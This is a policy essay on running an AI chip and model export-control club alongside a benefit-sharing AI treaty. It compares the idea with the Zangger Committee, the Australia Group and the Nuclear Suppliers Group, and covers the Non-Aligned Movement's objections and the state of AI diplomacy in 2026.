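# Running an AI chip and model supplier club beside a treaty that promises shared benefits

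## What an AI supplier club is and where AI treaty talks stand

A supplier club is an informal group of exporting states that apply common export rules, each through its own national law. States have run such clubs for nuclear, chemical and biological goods for decades. Two of them, the Zangger Committee and the Australia Group, work beside treaties that also promise their parties the peaceful benefits of the technology. An AI supplier club would apply the same method to AI chips and trained AI models. No such club exists yet, and neither does an AI treaty that promises shared benefits. Proposals for both exist, and a government that wanted both would have to make them compatible.

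Suppose a small island state joins an AI treaty, agreeing to let inspectors into its data centres in return for the right to share in the beneficial uses of AI. It then orders two thousand AI chips from an American company to forecast hurricanes and read hospital scans. The company applies for an export licence, the government permit required to ship certain goods abroad. The US government refuses because it belongs to a club whose members have agreed not to send powerful chips to countries with weak customs enforcement. The island tries a supplier in another member state and is refused again, because members have also agreed to consult before approving a sale that one of them has turned down.

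The island has not broken any of the treaty's rules. It had no say in the club's rules and has no office to appeal to. But the exporters may have good reason to think that smugglers would move the chips on to someone else.

The treaty in this story is imaginary, but the licence resembles a reported US rule. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report on the news aggregator Head Topics. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States and is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in third countries. It lets officials refuse exports but does not itself ban them.

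### Chips, compute and weights

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly many multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. They measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

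Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge. Inspectors can count exported chips in a building and return a year later to count them again, but a supplier cannot take back weights once it has handed over the file.

One or a few companies dominate each stage of making advanced AI chips, and a refusal at any stage can cut off a buyer's supply. Nvidia and a small number of rivals, most of them American, design the leading chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. It prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and ASML, in the Netherlands, has been the only company to sell them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory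 that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of that memory.

Belfield writes that each of the dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military or similar uses) controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. On those figures, an AI club could be smaller than the nuclear clubs and still cover more of its market. However, the figures date from 2024, and China is building its own supply chain, so a club without China would face a rival seller. Belfield also says his proposals assume that progress in AI will keep requiring more and more compute. Better algorithms, or ways to spread a training run over many small sites, would weaken the case for them. The concentration of chip making would also give a club no control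 over models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

Taiwan is part of the AI chip supply chain, but it could hardly sign a UN treaty on AI because it has no seat at the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It could still declare that it will follow a club's rules.

### Treaty duties and club commitments

Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, gives two practical reasons for governments to coordinate their controls: to keep a buyer refused by one country from getting the same goods from another, and to keep companies that obey a control from losing business to foreign competitors who are free to sell. Neither aim requires a treaty. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the four main export control groups as informal bodies that work by consensus. These are the Nuclear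 Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms and dual-use goods. Their members agree on guidelines and on control lists, which are published lists of items that need an export licence.

These agreements are political commitments, so a government that departs from the club's guidelines breaks no law, though it may have to explain itself to the other members. Casey notes that compliance with the Wassenaar lists is voluntary. Each government writes the lists into its own regulations, and its own officials decide on each licence application. A company that ships a listed item without a licence breaks the law of its own country.

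A state that ratifies a treaty becomes a party to it and has a legal duty to the other parties to do what the text requires. If it fails to deliver, they have grounds for a legal complaint. The island in the example therefore holds a legally binding promise, but no official anywhere has the job of carrying it out. The refusal rests on an understanding that has no legal force between states, yet customs officers enforce it at the dock.

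The difficulty is greater when the exporting state has also joined the treaty. It then owes the island access under the treaty and owes other club members restraint under the guidelines. A political commitment cannot cancel a treaty duty, so the exporter needs a reading of the treaty that allows refusals. SIPRI notes that the nuclear, chemical and biological clubs also have the support of UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to control trade in goods that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The resolution does not mention AI chips as such, so a club that restricted them would need another justification.

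The existing groups could not easily take on the job either. Russia belongs to three of the four and has used the consensus rule to veto new entries on their control lists. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have discussed semiconductor controls there and then adopted them as national or EU measures, outside the agreed list. Commentators have proposed replacement groups, but SIPRI finds they have gained little traction. The closest existing arrangements to an AI supplier club are therefore the United States' own chip controls and Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

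### The state of the talks in December 2026

A treaty that would give its parties a right of access to AI chips or models is still a proposal, and no public negotiation of one appears to be under way. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024, but it does not promise access to chips or models.

The United Nations process includes the most countries. In 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI, which produces an annual report, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states have a seat in the Dialogue (UN News, 2025), which first met in July 2026. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries that took part had never before joined any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

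He was speaking on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," as quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

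The benefits side of the summit was just as informal. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported a proposal from participants for governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of GPUs. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about three billion dollars in first pledges. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no donors named in the summit's closing declaration and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Even if fully funded, such pools and grants would be gifts that donors could withdraw, whereas a treaty with an access clause would give each party a right to its share. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

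Smaller groups of states have also issued calls. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call from Norway and Finland to control frontier AI models, the most advanced ones. By the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a French text, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron argued at the summit that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market. Buyers would then set terms for sellers, who usually set the terms themselves, but the proposal would not supply poorer states with chips or models.

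The United States and China, the two countries with the most to offer, are talking mainly to each other. In September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out four aims for the dialogue, none of which was access for other countries, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He wanted it to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

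The Shenzhen meeting produced a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same report quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Unless Washington changes its position, a treaty that promises access to AI would have to begin without the country whose companies design most of the leading chips.

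President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. Because the accord is between one government and companies in its own country, it creates no duty towards any other state.

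A supplier club could form sooner than a treaty because a few exporting governments can agree on a list of controlled exports without ratification. The Australia Group, for example, began in 1985, eight years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the same happened with AI, states outside the club would enter treaty negotiations with its export controls already in force against them.

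### Why the promise and the control conflict

The same chips can be used for purposes that a treaty would encourage and for those that a supplier club would exist to prevent. Two thousand GPUs that forecast hurricanes one month can help train a model for cyberattacks the next. Even if the buyer is honest when ordering, a later government may change the use or a thief may take the hardware. But a promise of access is of little use to a state if it covers only goods that nobody could misuse.

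Belfield's proposal tries to combine a supplier club with a treaty that promises shared benefits. An International AI Agency would promote research, access and benefit-sharing. It would also develop safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to check that states use what they receive only as declared. A Secure Chips Agreement would then allow only states that comply with the safeguards to import the most advanced chips. Without this restriction, anyone could buy the chips freely, and an offer of access would persuade no government to accept inspectors. The offer also supports the restriction, because an excluded state can see what it would have to do to qualify.

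This works only if inspectors can check the reason for a refusal and the buyer can fix it. SIPRI reports that US restrictions on advanced semiconductors for China have aimed to protect American technological leadership as well as to hold back China's military, and that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks. No inspection result could resolve a refusal meant to protect a technological lead or gain leverage in trade. Even a club concerned only with preventing harm would sometimes refuse a state in good standing, because inspectors report what a government has done, while a licensing officer has to guess what will happen after delivery. The island's weak customs service, for example, is a risk even though it breaks no rules.

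Anyone designing a treaty and a club together has to decide what the treaty shares. It could be chips, rented compute, copies of model weights, or only the use of a model that stays on its developer's servers. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools, which would give an exporter one guarded site to watch instead of twenty but would make an island rely on its neighbours. The designer must also set the condition for receiving a share and decide whether meeting it gives a right to be supplied or only a right to apply. The control list needs a technical threshold above which a chip or model requires a licence. The procedure for deciding applications has to establish who sees the reasons for a refusal, how long officials may take, and whether the buyer can ask for a review.

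Supplier clubs can run into trouble both by admitting a country and by leaving one out. Russia belongs to three of the existing groups and blocks additions to their lists. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its applications to the other three stalled, and it now runs national controls that go far beyond what the groups have agreed.

The club's offer to non-members may matter most to a country like Barbados. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the Bridgetown summit that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. Exporters normally attach conditions to a sale, such as a ban on resale or a right to inspect. Mottley asked for a condition that favours the buyer, a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency.

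## How the Zangger Committee and the Australia Group work beside their treaties

A small state that has joined the treaties on nuclear or chemical weapons already faces the problem that Mottley described at Bridgetown, because exporters wrote the supply rules without it. How much this affects the state depends on the club. The Zangger Committee's conditions apply mainly to buyers outside the nuclear treaty. Australia Group members require a licence decision for a listed item whatever its destination, and they may refuse a buyer that has joined every relevant treaty.

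### The Zangger Committee and the nuclear treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in March 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In Article IV, the parties promise to share the benefits of the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

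Article III, paragraph 2, of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless that material is under safeguards. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that can fuel a bomb. The treaty does not define that phrase, so each exporting government could have decided for itself which equipment counted, and exporters in the strictest countries would have lost sales to those in the most lenient.

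Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on which nuclear exports the treaty covered and on shared export terms that would keep competition between their companies fair. Some had not yet joined the treaty. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the Committee is named after him. In 1972 the members agreed on two memoranda. Memorandum A defines the materials as natural and depleted uranium, thorium, plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Memorandum B covers reactors, and plants and equipment for work such as enriching uranium, making fuel and reprocessing it after use.

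Each government accepted the memoranda by exchanging notes with the others and declaring that it would apply them through its own export law. Most also wrote identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who sent the texts to all the agency's member states in September 1974. A 1990 history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), states that these understandings "have no status in international law". The binding rule is Article III.2. In its working paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) says its work contributes to interpreting that paragraph.

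The Zangger Committee has a strong legal basis for its rules because they rest on a treaty provision. When a member refuses to sell a reactor without safeguards, it is carrying out a duty that every party to the treaty already has. A party outside the Committee may dislike how members define a listed item, but it can hardly object to the duty.

Members call the memoranda the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The memoranda set three conditions of supply for a buyer that has no nuclear weapons and has not joined the treaty. The buyer must not use the supplied material, or material produced with the supplied equipment, in a nuclear explosive. It must accept IAEA safeguards. It may not re-export the goods to another state outside the treaty unless that state also accepts safeguards.

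The sale of a listed pump that drives coolant through a reactor's core requires safeguards on the fuel in that reactor, because the fuel, unlike the pump, can supply material for a bomb. A fairly small purchase can therefore open a whole plant to inspectors.

For a state inside the treaty, these conditions add little. The NPT already requires a party without nuclear weapons to put its nuclear material under safeguards, and the Committee expects only that it will use the trigger list when deciding on its own re-exports. If the island in the earlier example had joined the NPT and wanted a research reactor, its membership would have met the Committee's main conditions, but no one would have been obliged to sell it one. Supplier governments could still refuse under national law or the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1994, members have agreed under those guidelines to approve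 a transfer only if they are satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has joined.

The trigger list also leaves out dual-use goods, because a machine tool used in both car factories and weapons laboratories is not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covered such goods in a separate list published in 1992.

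The members have revised the detailed annex to Memorandum B more than a dozen times, always by consensus. In 1984 they added equipment for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, to catch up with a decade of progress. The largest expansion, in 1994, covered laser and other enrichment methods. Some changes have relaxed the controls. Since November 2025, for example, heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, has been on the list only when the buyer wants it for a reactor. Members also send each other confidential yearly reports on their exports to states outside the treaty, according to the history in the NPT Briefing Book.

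The Committee now has 39 members, all parties to the NPT. The United States, China, Russia and Ukraine all put their names to the 2026 working paper, so the Committee has kept rival powers in one club, at least for a narrow technical task.

### What the nuclear review conferences have asked for

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. States excluded from the supplier clubs can comment on them at these conferences, and the Committee's working paper reproduces what the parties have agreed about its work. The 1975 final document noted the suppliers' common requirements without naming the Committee, and attached particular importance to the condition against weapons use. In 1985 the parties agreed that improvements to the Committee's list should keep up with technology.

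In 1990 a committee of the conference went further and named the group. It urged all states to adopt the Zangger requirements when dealing with countries outside the treaty. It also asked the group's members to make sure their rules did not hinder treaty parties from acquiring listed items for peaceful nuclear energy. The conference adopted no final document that year, so the request remained a committee text. In 2000 the final document included a similar request, which applied to "any supplier arrangement", asked for transparency, and tied the protection of peaceful uses to compliance with the treaty's other articles.

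Later conferences have added little. In 2010 the parties encouraged each other to use multilaterally agreed guidelines when writing their national controls. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without consensus, although the chair of the relevant committee repeated the request about peaceful uses in her 2022 report.

These texts cannot overturn a refusal, and the club's members can block any wording they dislike, because they sit in the conference and it works by consensus. Even so, the conferences have influenced the clubs, and in one case led to stricter terms of supply. The 1990 committee text also called on suppliers to sell only to states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had been inactive since 1978, adopted that condition at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, and the treaty's parties endorsed it in 1995.

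### The Australia Group and its five lists

Early in 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several governments responded with export controls. According to the *History* page on the Australia Group's website, the controls differed from country to country and buyers soon tried to get round them. Australia invited the governments concerned to coordinate, and 15 states and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

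The Australia Group's founders had no treaty clause on chemical exports to interpret. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but did not regulate trade in their ingredients, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was still under negotiation. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbade parties to help others make biological weapons, but the Group did not extend its controls to biological goods until the early 1990s.

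Under the Australia Group's present *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), each government declares that its controls are consistent with Article III of the BWC and Article I of the CWC, which forbid parties to help anyone acquire the weapons. In the group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC*, the members go further and call their participation an effective way to carry out the CWC's duties. The group still has a weaker treaty basis than the Zangger Committee, because the conventions require governments not to assist weapons programmes but do not ask exporters to agree on a list among themselves. The CWC also already has its own schedules, which are annexed lists of chemicals with rules for trading in them.

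The Australia Group publishes five control lists:

- chemicals from which someone could make chemical weapons, known as precursors;
- equipment for chemical plants, with related technology and software;
- equipment for biological work, with related technology and software;
- human and animal pathogens and toxins;
- plant pathogens.

The lists go beyond the conventions. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) of precursors has 91 entries. It gives the CWC schedule for 40, marks 25 as unscheduled and leaves the schedule column blank for 26. The 25 include sodium fluoride, a toothpaste ingredient, and dimethylamine, a common industrial chemical. A company can therefore need a licence to ship a chemical that is not on the treaty's schedules, even to a buyer whose government has fully complied with the treaty.

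The Australia Group defines controlled equipment by its physical properties. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reaction vessels that hold more than 100 litres and less than 20,000, if the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of glass, titanium, certain nickel alloys or other specified materials. It exempts equipment specially designed for civil uses, such as food processing or water purification, if the design makes it unsuitable for chemical weapons. The group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) names organisms, including the Ebola viruses and foot-and-mouth disease virus.

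The exporter's government decides whether to license exports of listed goods. It must refuse a licence if it judges that the buyer intends to use the goods for chemical or biological weapons, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Under the guidelines, each government makes this judgment alone, though members consult before approving a sale that another has refused. A government may speed up licences for destinations with an excellent record. It must also have a catch-all control for unlisted goods that may be going to a weapons programme. Inspectors do not check the goods after delivery unless the conventions or the terms of sale provide for it.

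The Australia Group's meetings have become more elaborate than its informal status suggests. According to Kolja Brockmann's review *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), the yearly plenary, usually held in Paris, takes policy decisions by consensus. Licensing officials meet separately and can change the control lists, mostly without going back to the plenary. Customs officers and prosecutors compare cases, technical experts discuss new technologies, and another session deals with countries that worry the members. The Group usually holds one further meeting each year, and members can adopt a list change between meetings if nobody objects by a deadline.

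Australia always chairs the Australia Group, and its foreign ministry runs the small secretariat. Brockmann sees continuity as an advantage of this arrangement, but also sees a risk that other members will leave the work to Australia. The Group now consists of 42 states and the European Union, and neither Russia nor China is a member.

Both conventions promise their parties cooperation for peaceful purposes. In the guidelines, members state that they do not intend to impede trade or cooperation "that could not contribute to" chemical or biological weapons or terrorism. Read literally, this protects very little trade in listed items, because members listed them for their potential to contribute to a weapon. The test for refusing a licence is more generous to buyers, because officials must find a weapons purpose or a significant risk of diversion.

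The Australia Group also argues on its website that licensing has a minimal effect on total trade and stops sales to only a few countries. That may well be true, but it gives no figures there, and members keep their refusals confidential. Total trade is a poor measure of the effect on the countries that are refused.

When the CWC was agreed, non-aligned states argued that its article on economic cooperation ruled out the Australia Group's trade barriers. The members held that their controls served the convention, and the Group continued to operate. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, non-aligned countries have repeatedly argued that they had already made binding commitments not to acquire these weapons.

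| | Zangger Committee | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | NPT, in force since 1970 | BWC, in force since 1975, and CWC, in force since 1997 |
| Start | 1971, after the treaty | 1985, before the CWC |
| Legal hook | A specific duty to export certain goods only under safeguards | General duties not to help others make the weapons |
| Members | 39 states, including the United States, China and Russia | 42 states and the EU, without China or Russia |
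| Lists | Nuclear material, and goods especially designed or prepared for nuclear use | Five lists, made up largely of dual-use goods |
| Effect of a listing | Safeguards on the item and related nuclear material | A licence decision by the exporter's government |
| Buyers affected | Mainly states outside the treaty | All destinations, including parties to the treaties |
| Position on shared benefits | No duty to supply; review conferences ask that controls not hamper parties' peaceful uses | An undertaking not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons |

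### Would either model work for AI?

Commercially, an AI club would look more like the Australia Group than the Zangger Committee. Reactor sales are rare and governments watch them closely, whereas private companies sell AI chips by the thousand, often through distributors, much as chemical companies sell solvents and valves. The Australia Group's members already license such private sales, check the middlemen and speed up trade with trusted destinations. An AI club could adopt those procedures with few changes.

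The risk from chips depends heavily on how many end up in the same place. Officials who judge applications one at a time can miss the danger in twenty licences for two hundred chips each, issued to different buyers, if all four thousand chips end up in one data centre. The Zangger conditions handle this problem better, because the sale of one listed part places the material used across the whole plant under safeguards. An AI club could similarly require that inspectors have access to any data centre that houses the listed chips it sells. But the Zangger Committee could leave inspections to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. AI has no such agency, though Belfield proposes one.

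An AI club modelled on either group would struggle to keep its lists current. Both groups list items that age slowly. A 5,000-litre glass-lined vessel is as useful for making poison gas now as it was in 1985. Chip designers bring out faster products every year or two, so a threshold that catches only the best chips today will soon catch ordinary ones. Apart from correcting minor errors, the Zangger Committee did not change its list between 2008 and 2014. Brockmann reports that outside observers also fault the Australia Group for slowness with new technologies, although it has reached consensus on list changes more consistently than the other export control groups. He adds that controls are hard to write while the technical features that would define an item are still changing. The Australia Group's procedure for changing lists between meetings would help an AI club, as long as no member objected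 to changes in order to protect its own companies' sales.

Nuclear inspectors look for possible theft by comparing the material that entered a plant with what is there now, but this doesn't work for AI models because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The closest parallel in the older clubs is probably the Australia Group's pathogen list, since a laboratory that receives one vial of a virus can grow more. Almost all control over such goods comes from deciding whether to ship them.

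The Australia Group's equipment list exempts technology and software "in the public domain", which it defines as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction. If an AI club copied this clause, it would exempt many models whose developers publish the weights, but officials would still have to decide about models whose licences limit who may pass them on. The exemption is sensible, but a treaty party might be refused a closed model while its universities downloaded an open one of nearly the same ability.

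The hardest feature to reproduce is the line between permitted and forbidden use. Nuclear, chemical and biological exporters can ask whether the buyer is building a weapon that a treaty bans. They will dispute the evidence, but they agree on what the question means. Governments have no such agreement about AI. Some worry about models that help with cyberattacks, others about surveillance, military targeting or systems that escape their operators' control, and several want to use AI for purposes that their neighbours fear. A club could still refuse sales that carried "a significant risk of diversion", but each exporter would have to decide for itself which uses counted as diversion, and commercial or strategic rivalry could easily influence that decision.

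AI chips also fail the Zangger test for listed goods, because hardly any are "especially designed or prepared" for dangerous AI. Their nuclear counterparts are the dual-use goods that the Committee leaves to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

An AI club could build on existing rules in one area, chemical and biological weapons. The duties not to help anyone make these weapons apply whatever the tool, so they would cover a government that knowingly supplied a model for designing a nerve agent. The Australia Group's catch-all rules also cover software, so they could apply to an unlisted model if the authorities told the exporter that a buyer might want it for such a weapon. Members discussed the benefits and risks of AI at their June 2026 plenary, but the public statement does not mention any controls on models (Australia Group, 2026). A club limited to preventing chemical and biological weapons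 would have a firmer legal basis than one with the general aim of making AI safe, but it would leave out most of the reasons that governments now give for controlling chips.

Governments that export AI chips and models could copy many practices of the Zangger Committee and the Australia Group without waiting for a treaty. They could publish common control lists, license exports under national law, adopt a catch-all control for unlisted items, hold expert meetings and share confidential reports among members. They could also send their rules to an international body for circulation, as the Zangger members did with the IAEA.

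For a buyer, the Zangger Committee's most useful feature is that accepting the safeguards required by Article III.2 of the treaty also meets the club's main demand. To get the same effect, an AI treaty would need a supply duty beside its access clause, such as a ban on exporting listed chips except to data centres under inspection. Exporters could then work out the technical definitions, and parties outside the club could question those definitions at review conferences. With only an access clause, exporters would have to decide for themselves which uses were dangerous, and could refuse a state that had kept all its promises.

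## The Non-Aligned Movement's case against nuclear supplier clubs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places a duty on suppliers in Article III.2 and has an access clause in Article IV, but its parties have never agreed on what the access clause requires of exporters. The most persistent complaint comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries founded during the Cold War by states outside both blocs. The complaint is mostly about the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which controls more goods than the Zangger Committee and attaches more conditions to selling them.

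Seven supplier states founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. It now has 48 members. *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that many developing countries question the group's legitimacy and see it as a "cartel" that keeps nuclear technology from them.

### What Article IV promises

Paragraph 1 of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with articles I and II". Article I forbids the states with nuclear weapons from giving them to anyone or helping others make them, and Article II forbids all other parties from acquiring them. In paragraph 2 of Article IV, the parties promise to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange"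 of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and each has a right to take part in it. The biological and chemical weapons conventions also promise the "fullest possible exchange", so arguments about one treaty soon extend to the other two.

The movement reads paragraph 2 as placing a duty on exporters. In its view, a government acts against the treaty if it blocks a sale to a party that has renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The movement also takes the right in paragraph 1 to cover the whole fuel cycle, including enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel.

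Suppliers stress Article IV's link to Articles I and II. According to Maletta and colleagues, the United States has argued that Article IV gives no unconditional right to receive technology, because the supplier must first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France argued in 2004 that the right of access covers only non-sensitive goods. It also suggested reviewing the NSG's rules in case they were "unduly stringent" on ordinary equipment, a concern consistent with the movement's position.

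Article IV's wording partly supports both sides. To "facilitate" an exchange is less than to supply the goods, so no party can use the article to demand a reactor from a particular seller. But a government that refuses an export licence to a willing company does more than decline to help, because it stops an exchange that would otherwise take place. The text also leaves open who decides whether a buyer is keeping to Articles I and II. The movement relies on the IAEA's inspectors, while suppliers rely on the exporting government, which will have to explain itself if the goods end up in a weapons programme.

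### What the movement objects to

Indonesia read the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) to the treaty's review conference on 4 May. The statement calls Article IV part of the "grand bargain" behind the treaty's near-universal support. The members complain that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, "including through non inclusive and targeted export control regimes".

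Part of this complaint is that the NSG's guidelines affect buyers who had no say in them. Governments accepted the treaty's duties by ratifying it, but governments that sell nuclear goods wrote the guidelines later. In a 2024 working paper, the movement argued that states should instead deal with proliferation through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements".

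Maletta and colleagues doubt that such an agreement would work as well. The NSG updates its control lists every year, and they argue that a UN body bound by consensus would struggle to keep pace with technology, while one that dropped consensus would see governments apply the rules less uniformly. They add that the NSG publishes its lists for anyone to use. In 2015 its chair reported that 15 states outside the group had fully aligned their export controls with the lists. These are good arguments for the quality of the lists, but a government could accept them and still want a say in rules it has to live with. Some governments take part in both groups. South Africa belongs to both the NSG and the movement, and Brazil, an observer in the movement, has chaired the NSG.

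The movement also objects to conditions that the treaty does not contain. In its working paper *Safeguards* (2025), written before the review conference, it asks exporters to lift all restrictions on parties with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which put all of a country's peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection. It insists that voluntary measures must not become legal obligations. It also cites Article III, under which safeguards must "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". In the May statement, it extends the argument to small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories, and asks that they not create "new benchmarks" that disadvantage developing countries.

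The movement takes a much stricter line on states that have stayed out of the treaty. In the safeguards paper, it says they must accept comprehensive safeguards and join the treaty before receiving nuclear cooperation. In the May statement, it calls for enforcement of the ban on supplying uninspected non-parties "without exception or further delay". It is also deeply concerned that certain non-parties have obtained materials and expertise for weapons, some of it from nuclear-weapon states. The movement names no states, but the nuclear-armed states that have never joined the treaty are India, Pakistan and Israel. India and Pakistan belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, though not to the group of treaty parties within it that writes these papers.

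The movement accepts the treaty and comprehensive safeguards as conditions of nuclear supply, but wants exporters to apply the same conditions to everyone and stop adding new ones. It also wants the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards themselves, which the treaty does not require.

### How the conditions of supply grew

The NSG's early guidelines, like the Zangger conditions, required safeguards only on the goods sold and the material they helped to produce. A buyer outside the treaty could therefore run an uninspected plant alongside an inspected reactor. In 1992, members closed this gap by making comprehensive (full-scope) safeguards a condition of selling trigger-list items to any state without nuclear weapons.

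This condition did not burden most treaty parties, because Article III already required them to accept such safeguards. It also gave them an advantage over India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not accepted such safeguards. The Non-Aligned Movement still asks for this rule. Of all the NSG's conditions, it is the easiest to defend to a state that has joined the treaty.

The events that led to the 1992 changes also made suppliers warier of treaty parties, however. Investigators had just uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a treaty party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors had been checking what Iraq declared, and it had not declared the programme. In the same year the NSG adopted its list of dual-use goods, and its members began notifying one another when they refused a licence. After that, a treaty party with a clean inspection record could still be refused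 a licence for a machine tool.

In September 2008 the members exempted India from the full-scope condition. India had never joined the treaty, its 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation, and it had tested weapons again in 1998. The United States had pressed for the exemption so that it could carry out a civil nuclear agreement with India, which the two governments signed that October. The decision let members sell trigger-list goods to India for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, while India's military facilities stayed closed to inspectors. In return India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones, continue its voluntary halt to testing and follow the NSG's guidelines when it exported.

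Supporters of the exemption argued that India was never going to give up its weapons, so inspecting some of its reactors was better than continuing to refuse it nuclear trade. That may be right about India, but the exemption made treaty membership worth less. To qualify for a reactor, a treaty member without nuclear weapons has to renounce them and open all its nuclear material to inspectors, whereas India kept its weapons and opened only its civil plants. Importing fuel for its power stations could also free more of India's own uranium for bombs, even if none of the imported fuel left the inspected reactors.

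Pakistan has long complained of special treatment for India, but from a different position. It too has nuclear weapons, has stayed out of the treaty and has declared that it adheres to the NSG's guidelines, yet it has received no exemption. Because both countries have the same status under the treaty, Pakistan can claim a double standard in the strict sense. Suppliers can reply that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the 2008 decision applied only to India and set no general criteria that Pakistan could try to meet, or that a supplier could cite when turning Pakistan down.

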